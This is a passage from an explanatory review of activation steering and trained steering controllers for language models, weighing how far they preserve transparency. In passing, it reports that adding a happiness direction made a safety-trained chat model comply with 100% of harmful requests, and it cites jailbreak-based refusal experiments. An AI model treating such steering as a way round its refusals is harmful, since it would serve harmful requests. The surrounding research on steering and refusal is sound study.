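# Trained Controllers for Interpretable Steering Directions and the Loss of Transparency

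## Steering directions and the transparency they were meant to give

Activation steering, also called activation engineering or representation engineering, changes what a language model writes without changing the weights it learned in training. While the model runs, an engineer adds a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal calculations to make the text more formal, for example, or more truthful. The vector usually has a name such as "honesty" or "formality". Much of the method's appeal came from these names, because they let the engineer explain in one sentence what had changed in the model.

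Newer methods give part of the engineer's job to a controller, an additional trained component that decides which vector to add, when, and how strongly. People disagree about whether the one-sentence answer still holds when a controller is used. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what the plain method does and what kind of transparency its proponents claimed for it.

### Activations and the residual stream

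A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write one layer as two additions:

$$h_{\text{res}} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{ATTN}(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)})), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h_{\text{res}} + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\text{res}}))$$

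Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$. ATTN (attention) brings in information from other tokens, FFN (a feed-forward network) processes each token separately, and LN rescales the vector to a standard size. ATTN and FFN each add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, typically a few thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

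Because each layer only adds to the stream, anything an engineer adds at layer 15 is still in the sum at the end. It also passes through every later layer and changes what those layers compute. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the two effects as separate terms. The first is the added vector itself, which anyone can write down. The second is a remainder for the later layers' response, which depends on the rest of the network.

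A direction is a fixed vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such vectors exist. An early hint came from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis (some concepts are directions) from a strong one (all are), and find much better support for the weak form. Steering needs only the weak form, as long as the concept being steered is one of those represented as a direction.

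### How to find a direction

The commonest recipe is a difference of means. An engineer collects texts that show the concept and texts that don't, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} h_i$$

$P$ is the set of texts with the concept, and $N$ is the set without it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 generated texts in each set. Ideally the texts come in pairs that differ only in the concept, so that everything else cancels. A similar method takes the difference within each pair and then finds the main axis along which those differences vary (their first principal component). Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) mostly used this second method in *Representation Engineering*, and found that 5 to 128 examples were usually enough.

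A linear probe is a small classifier trained to tell from an activation $h$ whether the concept is present. With two classes it computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability, and the learned weights $w$ can serve as the direction. A vector that is good for detecting a concept may be useless for producing it. Zou and colleagues tested several recipes on the concept of utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the person in it. The probe's direction classified most accurately, but adding it to the model's activations changed the output little or not at all.

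Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work the other way round, since nobody names a concept at the start. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \quad \text{with most } f_i(h) = 0$$

Each dictionary entry is a feature. The features get short labels only after training, from a person or, more usually now, another language model that reads the texts on which each feature is most active. To steer with a feature, one adds its direction $d_i$ to the model's activations. *CorrSteer* (2025), for example, multiplies the direction by the feature's average activation on samples where the model succeeded at the task, which keeps the added vector near its natural size, and adds it only while the model is generating text.

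With a difference of means or a probe, a person first chooses a concept and builds a dataset around it, whereas an SAE label is a guess about a vector that already exists. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They point out that an engineer who wants an honesty feature may not find one in an SAE's dictionary. They also counted seven papers that compared ways of computing a direction from contrasting activations, and difference of means performed best in six of them.

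### Adding it

Steering itself is one line:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the direction $d$ is added to the activation $h$. In a toy model whose activations have three numbers, if $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 2$, the steered activation is $h + \alpha d = (3.2, -1, 2.1)$. A negative coefficient pushes the activation away from the concept. The engineer also has to choose the layer and the tokens at which to add the vector.

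The value of $\alpha$ means little on its own, because its effect depends on the size of the activations and on which tokens the vector is added to. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), tried coefficients up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, because Qwen's activations at the chosen layer were smaller. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used coefficients up to 3 when adding the vector at every token, and up to 50 or 80, depending on the model, when adding it only at the last token of the prompt. One remedy is to scale the push by the activation's length, $h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{d}$, where $\hat{d}$ has length one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this so that a given $\alpha$ means the same thing at every layer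 and in every model.

In practice, people find the steering coefficient by trial and error. *Playing Devil's Advocate* does this carefully. It used half the questions for tuning, tried a grid of coefficients on them, and kept the one at which the vector's effect stood out most from that of ten random vectors. It then fixed that coefficient for the test runs, so every input was steered with the same strength.

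### Two claims under one word

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" (Zou et al., 2023) proposed studying a network by starting with whole concepts. Mechanistic interpretability starts with neurons and the connections between them, and Zou and colleagues thought it had trouble scaling up to complex behaviour. They extracted an honesty direction and used it to tell, on over 90% of unseen examples, whether the prompt had instructed the model to be honest or dishonest. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting this direction. When they subtracted it, a model that had correctly named Everest as the highest mountain placed that mountain in the United States. The paper aimed to make the model itself transparent. The direction was supposed to show how the network represents honesty, and they used steering to confirm it.

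By 2025 a second claim had joined this one. Wehner and colleagues list understanding and control as separate advantages of the method. They complain that fine-tuning (further training of the weights) makes "uninterpretable, non-sparse changes to the weights", whereas steering isolates the concept of interest. They add that a user with a labelled knob may get some tacit feel for what happens inside the model. The complaint about fine-tuning concerns the intervention, so it would hold even if the rest of the network remained a black box.

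The claim about the model is harder to support. Successful steering is rather weak evidence for it, because many different vectors can steer the same behaviour. Wehner and colleagues cite work that found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors, each of which made a model write code. These vectors can't all be *the* representation of coding. The claim about the intervention looks almost trivially true, because the engineer added a known vector at a known layer with a known coefficient, which fully describes the intervention.

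Adding 4 units of $d$ is arithmetic, but calling this "adding formality" makes a claim about the model. A person can understand the intervention only to the extent that the label is right, so its transparency depends partly on that claim. There is a good deal of evidence that directions and labels are unreliable, and some researchers conclude that there was never much transparency to lose.

### From Lipton's three senses to four questions

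We need to define "transparent" before we can say whether a controller destroys transparency. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning papers used "interpretable" as though everyone agreed on its meaning, and wrote that "any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition". He distinguished three senses of transparency, which researchers still use to classify models, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

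A system is *simulatable* if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. It has *algorithmic transparency* if we understand its training procedure well enough to say, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

Lipton was writing about ordinary predictive models, and a steered language model as a whole fails all three tests. The edit alone does much better. Anyone can simulate the addition, though not its effect on the later layers. The edit consists of one direction and one number, each with a plain description. If the direction is a difference of means, the training procedure is two averages and a subtraction, which give the same vector every time on the same data. An SAE direction is less transparent in this respect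 because it comes from training a neural network. Its label is also closer to what Lipton calls a post-hoc explanation, which is added afterwards and doesn't show how the direction works. He warned that such explanations can be plausible but misleading.

Lipton also had a view about why people want interpretability in the first place. They want it when a good test score doesn't settle the matter, often because the system will meet situations that the test didn't contain. An explanation that gives no help with those situations hasn't done its job, however tidy it is. Putting this together with the three senses gives four questions that an auditor could ask about any steering intervention:

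1. What does each direction mean?
2. When does it act, and how strongly?
3. Why this direction and this strength, and not others?
4. Does knowing all of that let someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs?

In Lipton's terms, what a direction means is a question of decomposability. When and how strongly to steer is a question of simulatability, or whether a person could simulate the edit. Why an edit was chosen is a question of algorithmic transparency, applied to the human or trained process that chose it. Prediction tests whether the answers to these questions are useful, and is not one of Lipton's senses of transparency.

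### A fixed formality direction

In a simple invented example that can serve as a baseline, a company wants its customer-service model to write more formally. An engineer takes 200 customer questions, writes a formal and a casual answer to each, and computes the difference of means at layer 16. After a sweep, she chooses $\alpha = 4$ and adds the scaled vector at every token the model generates. Style is relatively easy to steer. Wehner and colleagues counted ten papers that succeeded in steering language or style and none that failed, though they caution that failures with any concept are less likely to be published.

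The direction means whatever separates the formal answers from the casual ones in those 200 pairs. An auditor can get a decent idea of what that is by reading the pairs, but unintended differences between the answers are a known weakness. If the formal answers also happen to be longer, for example, the direction will partly encode length, though the auditor has a fair chance of noticing.

The steering is applied at every token with a coefficient of 4. An intervention record, which logs the directions added at each token and their coefficients, would therefore repeat the same line throughout, and an auditor could write it before the model generated any text.

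A person chose the steering direction because the company wanted formal replies, and chose the value 4 because it was the best in the sweep. That person can defend both choices, and anybody can rerun the sweep.

An auditor who knows a steering direction, its label and its coefficient can predict only some of its effects. With a formality direction, the auditor can predict that replies will be more formal on average, but not how formal a particular reply will be or what else will change. Side effects can be large and hard to predict from this information. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness direction to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a chat model with safety training, its compliance with a set of harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%. Adding a sadness direction left compliance at 0%.

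Even the simplest case, a fixed vector, isn't fully transparent, and what it fails to predict shouldn't be counted against a controller. It is easy to explain exactly when and why a fixed vector is applied, because nothing happens at run time that needs explaining. A controller can make both harder to explain, since its function is to vary the timing and strength of steering.

### Why one coefficient is not enough

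The customer-service model receives two messages, one written in slang and emoji and the other a letter from a law firm. The model would have answered the letter formally anyway, so a push of 4 toward formality may make that reply stilted or garbled. The same push may be too weak to make the reply to the slang message formal.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out why this should happen, in a simplified model of next-token prediction. Let $M(z)$ measure how much likelier token $z$ is, on a log scale, after texts with the concept than after texts without it. It follows from their set-up that steering reweights the probabilities like this:

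$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) \;\propto\; p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $c$ is the context, the text so far. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of the steered distribution. But that average climbs as $\alpha$ grows, and sooner or later it overtakes every token except those at the very top. Most tokens therefore rise to a single peak and then fall. Where the peak lies depends on $c$, because the average does. A context that already leans towards the concept will usually start from a higher average, and so get past its peak at a smaller coefficient. They conclude that $\alpha$ should adapt to the prompt.

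They also show that for small $\alpha$ the model's overall prediction error grows with $\alpha^2$, so even slight steering adds some error, and doubling a small $\alpha$ roughly quadruples it. When $\alpha$ is very large, the output stops depending on the prompt. With a joy direction at $\alpha = 200$, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". They concede that their theorems rest on an unrealistic assumption, that every context belongs to exactly one concept, but both the rise and fall and the quadratic growth in error at small $\alpha$ appeared in their tests on eleven language models.

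Cruder measurements give similar results. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of personality traits. Expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate values and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A minority of traits, mostly to do with style or formatting, gained from stronger steering, so formality may tolerate it better than most traits. Steering also moves the model away from the intended behaviour on some inputs, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls anti-steerable. Wehner and colleagues report that such inputs occur even when steering works on average, especially among examples that already showed the concept.

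In 2023, Zou and colleagues noted a drawback of their fixed vectors, which push every input the same way, and tried two alternatives that involve no trained controller. One computes a fresh vector for each input by running it under two opposite instructions and taking the difference. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 35.9% unsteered, 42.4% with a fixed vector and 54.0% with fresh ones. The fresh vectors change direction as well as strength, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficient. The method also needs over three times the computation at run time.

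The other alternative keeps the direction and varies only the sign of the push: $h' = h + \mathrm{sign}(h \cdot d)\, d$. If the activation already points towards "harmful", the edit pushes it further that way, and otherwise it pushes it the other way. The method was tested on Vicuna-13B with 500 instructions, half of them harmful. Under a hand-written jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals), the unsteered model refused 65% of the harmful instructions, compared with 78% with plain addition and 84% with the sign rule. Without a jailbreak, the unsteered model followed 94% of the harmless instructions, compared with 86% with plain addition and 88% with the sign rule. These gains over plain addition are modest, but the input-dependent coefficient has only two possible values and needs no training, so an auditor can still read it easily. Two years later, Wehner and colleagues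 suggested going further and training a small model to predict the right direction for each new situation.

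## How trained controllers choose, weight or generate interventions

Fixed steering adds the same vector, $\alpha d$, to every activation. A controller makes the coefficient, the direction or both depend on the activation it is about to change:

$$h' = h + \alpha(h)\, d(h)$$

All of the designs below leave the language model's weights frozen. Some keep $d$ fixed and vary only $\alpha$, while others also change the direction. The learned part ranges from a few statistics and a threshold to a second network nearly as large as the model it steers.

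The smaller controllers compare the activation with one vector, the read direction, and then add another, the write direction. In the customer-service example, the label "formality" belongs to the write direction. The read direction may have its own label or none.

### Gates that detect a condition

Adding a refusal direction to every activation makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a switch in front of the direction. Their method, CAST, needs a second vector $r$, the condition vector, which stands for a type of input such as harmful prompts:

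$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha d, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_r h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_r h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $r$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The expression simplifies to $|r \cdot h| / (\lVert r \rVert \lVert h \rVert)$. Because of the absolute value, an activation pointing directly away from "harmful" scores as high as one pointing directly towards it. Once the score passes the threshold $\theta$, CAST adds the refusal direction at every later step of the reply.

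Lee and colleagues computed both vectors from contrasting texts, using first principal components. For the refusal direction, they combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings, refusing or complying, to get 10,000 contrasting pairs. For the harmfulness condition, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and paired each with a harmless instruction. They then used a grid search to choose the threshold, whether to trigger above or below it, and the layer at which to check it. They set the steering strength and steering layers by hand.

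CAST involves no gradient training, so it barely counts as a trained controller. It is a useful reference point because a person can state its rule in words, such as "if the input looks like hate speech or adult content, refuse." One rule can combine several conditions, each with its own vector and threshold.

CAST's switch is either on or off for a whole reply. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced it with a dial that moves at every token and layer. Their method, DSAS, computes a gate value between 0 and 1 and uses it to mix the original activation with the steered one. If the steering is plain addition, the mixture reduces to

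$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha d, \qquad g(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The gate $g$ is a linear probe of the kind used to find directions, and $w$ is its read direction. At each layer, the probe learns to distinguish texts that show the unwanted behaviour (the source set) from texts that steering should leave alone (the control set). Its estimated probability that an activation came from the source set is the fraction of the full push applied. For the customer-service model, the source set would be casual replies. A token from a slang reply might get a gate value of 0.9, and a token from a letter to a law firm 0.05.

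Evaluating the probe takes little compute, about two operations per dimension of the activation, because it has only one trained number per dimension plus a constant. Nobody has labels for which individual tokens make a text toxic or casual, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained each probe on activations averaged over a whole text and then applied it to single tokens. They argue that the average is a more stable signal than noisy token labels would be. Even so, the token-level strengths come from a classifier that was never trained on single-token activations.

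Another version trains the gate and the steering function together. With the steering loss alone, the gate drifted to values near 1 on every input, which turned the method back into unconditional steering. Making the gate selective required an added penalty for changing activations from the control set.

### A gate for each dimension

CAST and DSAS both scale the whole vector $d$ by a single number. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argue that this moves many dimensions of the activation for no benefit, either because they carry no information about the concept or because they already have a suitable value. GAPS adds two yes-or-no masks to an existing gate $g$:

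$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot d$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so a zero in either mask removes that dimension from the push.

The mask $m^{\text{sep}}$ is the same for every input. For each dimension, GAPS estimates the probability that a randomly chosen source text has a higher value than a randomly chosen target text (one that shows the wanted behaviour). A probability of one half means that the dimension gives no information about the concept. GAPS keeps only dimensions whose estimated probability is at least seven standard deviations from one half. With 700 texts on each side, this means below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

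The mask $m^{\text{post}}$ changes from token to token. GAPS fits two bell curves to each dimension, one for source texts and one for target texts, and steers the dimension only if its current value is likelier under the source curve. All of this uses means, variances and rankings from data the engineer already collected to compute $d$, with no gradient training.

At a fixed limit on lost capability, DSAS alone cut Gemma-3 4B's rate of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS cut it to 0.48%. Most of the improvement came from the mask that changes with the token.

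The masks make interventions harder to audit. Suppose $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, and the masks remove the third dimension for one token. The model then receives a multiple of $(0.6, 0, 0)$, whose cosine similarity with $d$ is only 0.6. The label describes $d$, and it's unclear how well it describes the masked vector. Since the masked dimensions can change at every token, a complete record of the intervention would have to list the remaining dimensions for each token.

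### A coefficient trained on the output

DSAS trains its gate to recognise a kind of text. Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS) trains its gate on what the steered model goes on to write. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, define it as

$$h' = h + (c \cdot [h\ \ 1])\, d$$

$[h\ \ 1]$ is the activation $h$ with a 1 appended, so the vector $c$ has one more entry than $h$, and its last entry acts as a constant. Hsu and colleagues call $c$ a sensing vector. The model has a separate $c$ and $d$ after each layer.

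Setting it up takes two steps. An engineer first extracts each $d$ from a probe, using up to 200 prompts labelled for the concept, and freezes it. She then collects a handful of prompts that don't mention the desired behaviour, paired with completions that show it. Hsu and colleagues used ten such pairs per task. All the sensing vectors start at zero, so at the outset the model runs unsteered. Training adjusts them to make the example completions likelier, token by token:

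$$\min_{c}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{t} -\log p\big(z^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}_{<t};\, c\big)$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is a prompt and $z^{(i)}$ its completion. This replaces the sweep over coefficients. On Llama-3.1-8B, tuning took 195 seconds on average, compared with 3,910 for a grid search over a single fixed coefficient.

CLAS is still a tiny controller. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so CLAS trains $32 \times 4{,}097 = 131{,}104$ parameters, compared with the model's eight billion. DSAS would train the same number if applied at every layer, and both methods start by computing $w \cdot h + b$, but their outputs mean different things. A DSAS gate value of 0.9 estimates how likely it is that the activation came from the unwanted texts, and anyone can check that estimate on labelled examples. CLAS coefficients reflect only what made ten completions more likely during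 training. They have no upper limit and can be negative, which pushes the model away from the labelled concept.

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, extended CLAS to several directions at once, for example "Arabic" and "formal". Each attribute $a$ gets its own frozen direction and its own gate, and the pushes add up:

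$$h' = h + \sum_a \alpha^{(a)}(h)\, d^{(a)}$$

They found that the ordinary training loss could let the gates shrink until they had almost no effect. To prevent this, they added a penalty $\lambda(\alpha - \alpha_\star)^2$, averaged over tokens and layers, which pulls every coefficient towards $\alpha_\star$, the best constant strength for that model. The penalty also gives the coefficients a reference value, which the original CLAS lacks.

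Gurgurov and colleagues found that combining separately trained gates worked worse than prompting alone. Across nine models and 126 pairings of a language with a behaviour, the separately trained gates scored 64.8 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for prompting and 49.6 for constant coefficients. Freezing one gate and training the other around it raised the score to 78.3, and training both together raised it to 82.5.

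The likely reason is that each gate reads activations that the other gate has already altered at earlier layers. Joint training lets the gates adjust to one another, but it also makes the gate for "Arabic" in a model steered towards formal Arabic different from the gate for "Arabic" in general, even though its direction and label are unchanged. An auditor who had studied one combination of gates would therefore have to examine each new combination separately.

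### Controllers that choose from a dictionary

All the controllers described so far work with one or a few directions that a person picked beforehand. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains tens of thousands of directions, and a controller can learn to pick among them.

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, have their controller pick one feature per token. Their method, CRL, works at a single layer:

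$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_{j}, \qquad j = \arg\max_i\; \pi_i(h)$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\pi$ is a two-layer neural network that scores each of about 16,000 features. The highest-scoring feature gets amplified. The coefficient $\alpha$ comes from averages over training samples that the model answered correctly and stays the same for every token. Cho and colleagues tried three rules for varying it token by token, but all three lowered scores on the two benchmarks they report.

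Training uses reinforcement learning because there is no list of correct features to learn from. The network picks features at random, with probability in proportion to their scores. The model then completes its answer, which earns a reward, such as 1 for a correct multiple-choice answer and 0 for a wrong one. The PPO algorithm raises the scores of features that led to a higher reward than a second network, the critic, predicted. At each step, CRL restricts the choice to a pool of features. The pool starts with a small set, such as features that are often active, and grows as new ones become active in the text. This keeps the controller from settling on the same few features.

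The resulting record is short, with one labelled feature per token and a constant strength, but the network that chooses the features is large. In Gemma-2-2B, where the activation has 2,304 entries, a network with a hidden layer of the same width has roughly 43 million trained parameters.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, let the controller adjust many features at once. Their method, FSRL, trains an adapter that computes a vector $v$ with one entry for every feature in the dictionary:

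$$v = \mathrm{sign}(W_a h + b_a)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|W_a h + b_a| - \tau\big), \qquad h' = h + D v$$

The columns of $D$ are the frozen feature directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula moves each raw score towards zero by a learned threshold, and sets it to zero if its magnitude is no larger than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.3, a score of −0.9 becomes −0.4, and a score of 0.2 becomes 0. The controller can thus strengthen a feature, weaken it or leave it alone. After training, the average token had 95 non-zero entries in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 58 in the 9-billion-parameter one.

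The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The objective, called SimPO, rewards the steered model for finding the preferred answer likelier by a margin $\gamma$, and a penalty on the size of $v$ keeps the number of active features down:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

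The adapter that Ferrao and colleagues call lightweight has a single layer but many parameters, because $W_a$ has a row for each feature and a column for each dimension of the activation. For the smaller Gemma model, with a dictionary of 65,536 features, the adapter has about 151 million trained parameters, more than a thousand times as many as CLAS trains in a larger model. The adapter for the 9-billion-parameter model has about 59 million, because that model's dictionary is smaller.

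The formula above slightly simplifies FSRL's implementation. SAE feature activations are never negative, so the implementation adds $v$ to the current feature activations, sets any negative result to zero, and converts the change back into an activation. If a feature's activation is 0.3 and the adapter outputs −0.5, the feature drops by only 0.3, and if it is already 0, it doesn't change. A record of $v$ alone would overstate how much the adapter suppressed, so an intervention record for FSRL should log the change in each feature.

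### Networks that write the vector themselves

A dictionary limits a controller to directions that somebody has already found. Some designs remove that limit by having a network generate a new vector on demand from a text description.

SteerVLM does this for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, have the user write two opposing prompts, such as "Volunteering feels fulfilling" and "Volunteering feels obligatory". Write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the model's activations on these prompts, and $u$ for the activation that the current token would have had without steering. The edit is

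$$h' = h + \lambda\, g(s, p_+, p_-) \odot s, \qquad s = S(h, u, p_+, p_-)$$

The network $S$ is a small attention network that compresses its inputs to an eighth of their width, compares them, and outputs a proposed change $s$. The gate $g$ is a multilayer network that scales each dimension of $s$ by a number between 0 and 1. GAPS also gates each dimension separately, but an auditor can trace a closed gate in GAPS to two bell curves. Here, several layers of trained weights compute the gate's value.

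Siyakumar and colleagues used the same $S$ and $g$ at many layers and trained them on about 61,000 images with example answers, using the ordinary next-token loss. The module is about 0.14% the size of the model it steers. It stores no direction that could be labeled, and the closest thing to one is the pair of prompts.

HyperSteer goes further in the same direction. A hypernetwork is a network whose output serves as part of another network, and in HyperSteer that output is a steering vector. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, give it a steering prompt $s$, for instance "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the user's request $x$:

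$$h' = h + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mathcal{H}(s, x)$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is a copy of the language model with its later layers removed and a small network attached that turns the final activation into a vector. The whole copy is trained, while the model being steered stays frozen. In the best version, every layer of the copy also receives the steered model's activations on the user's request. Training again maximizes the likelihood of example outputs. The examples cover about 16,000 steering prompts from AxBench, a benchmark whose prompts come from the labels of SAE features.

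They also tested it with AxBench. A judge model scores each output from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's request and for following the steering prompt, and combines the three scores. In the table, "Seen" means the steering prompt appeared in training, though the user requests were new.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen | Gemma-2-2B, unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
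| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector per concept) | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | – | 0.602 | – |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | – | 0.777 | – |
| HyperSteer, steering prompt only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with access to the model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

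HyperSteer outperformed ReFT-r1 vectors on steering prompts it had not seen in training, even though those vectors were trained for the concepts being tested. It did worse than prompting on these unseen steering prompts and only matched prompting on familiar ones. Access to the model's activations and the size of the hypernetwork each account for a large part of HyperSteer's success. Gemma-2-2B has 26 transformer blocks, and in a smaller test on unseen steering prompts, the score rose from 0.549 with 2 blocks in the hypernetwork to 0.623 with 20.

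A HyperSteer vector is harder to interpret. A person can read the steering prompt, which describes what the user wants, but nobody has examined the vector itself, which may be new for every request. Sun and colleagues compared 2,500 of these vectors. Vectors for the same concept were very similar, but vectors for different concepts also resembled each other when their prompts shared a template or wording. This suggests that part of each vector reflects the prompt's phrasing.

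Other designs fall between choosing and generating an intervention. K-Steering, which Gurgurov and colleagues used as a baseline, trains a classifier for several attributes and uses its gradient to steer. The gradient is the direction in which changing the activation would most increase the wanted attribute's score. K-Steering therefore also produces a new direction for each input, but each direction is tied to a named attribute.

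### Adapters that learn the direction as well

Long before CLAS, engineers were already training small modules on example outputs to specialise frozen models, and they had no interest in labelled directions. The standard method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds a trained correction to one of the model's weight matrices $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ is small, so the correction needs $r(m+n)$ trained numbers instead of $mn$.

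*ReFT* (2024) moved the correction from the weights to the activations. The paper gives two versions:

$$\text{LoReFT:}\quad h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh) \qquad\qquad \text{DiReFT:}\quad h' = h + W_2^\top(W_1 h + b)$$

In these formulas, $W$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices with $r$ rows each, separate from the model's weights. $R$ also has $r$ rows, which must be perpendicular to each other and have length one. LoReFT replaces the activation's current values along the rows of $R$, given by $Rh$, with the values $Wh + b$. DiReFT drops the perpendicularity requirement and the subtraction, so it takes less compute to train. For text generation, both methods are trained with the same next-token loss as CLAS and act only on a chosen number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt.

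On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT and DiReFT each trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. Averaged over eight commonsense benchmarks, LoReFT scored 80.2%, DiReFT 79.0% and LoRA 74.7%. On arithmetic, LoRA scored 46.9%, LoReFT 42.6% and DiReFT 40.6%. The paper suggests that an edit to the prompt loses its effect over a long chain of reasoning.

The paper's conclusion calls ReFT "more interpretable than any existing PEFTs", meaning parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA. The support for this claim is mostly that LoReFT's formula comes from an interpretability technique, which tests whether a set of directions encodes a concept. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the concept, copies the values along those directions from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it should. LoReFT keeps the formula but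 replaces the copied values with learned ones, $Wh + b$, which removes the second input and, with it, the link to a particular concept. The paper's main experiments measure task performance. It leaves open why ReFT works, but suggests that its power may come from creating new causal pathways in the model.

Later work has both compared methods against ReFT and built on it. ReFT-r1, a version with one vector per concept, was the best activation-steering method on AxBench before HyperSteer. When Sun and colleagues trained their hypernetwork to reproduce ReFT vectors instead of training it on example outputs, it performed about as well. Hsu and colleagues used rank-1 DiReFT as a baseline for CLAS and found its learned directions only slightly better than random ones at detecting concepts.

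### The same formula with one part frozen

That baseline is closer to CLAS than the different names suggest. Split the sensing vector $c$ into its first entries $w$ and its final constant $b$. Then

$$h + (c \cdot [h\ \ 1])\,d \;=\; h + d\,(w^\top h + b) \;=\; (I + d\,w^\top)\,h + b\,d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every column of the matrix $d\,w^\top$ is a multiple of $d$, so it has rank 1, and whatever $h$ is, the edit moves it along $d$. DiReFT at rank 1 is

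$$h + w_2\,(w_1^\top h + b)$$

The two formulas are identical if $d$ replaces $w_2$ and $w$ replaces $w_1$. CLAS uses a probe to fix the write direction before training and trains only the read direction and the constant, while DiReFT trains all three. For activations with $k$ numbers, CLAS therefore trains $k+1$ numbers per layer and DiReFT trains $2k+1$.

A two-dimensional example shows what freezing $d$ does and doesn't determine. Let $d = (0, 1)$ represent formality and let $c = (0.5, -1, 0.2)$.

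- For $h = (2, 1)$ the coefficient is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 + 0.2 = 0.2$, and the steered activation is $(2, 1.2)$.
- For $h = (4, 1)$ the coefficient is $0.5 \times 4 - 1 \times 1 + 0.2 = 1.2$, and the steered activation is $(4, 2.2)$.

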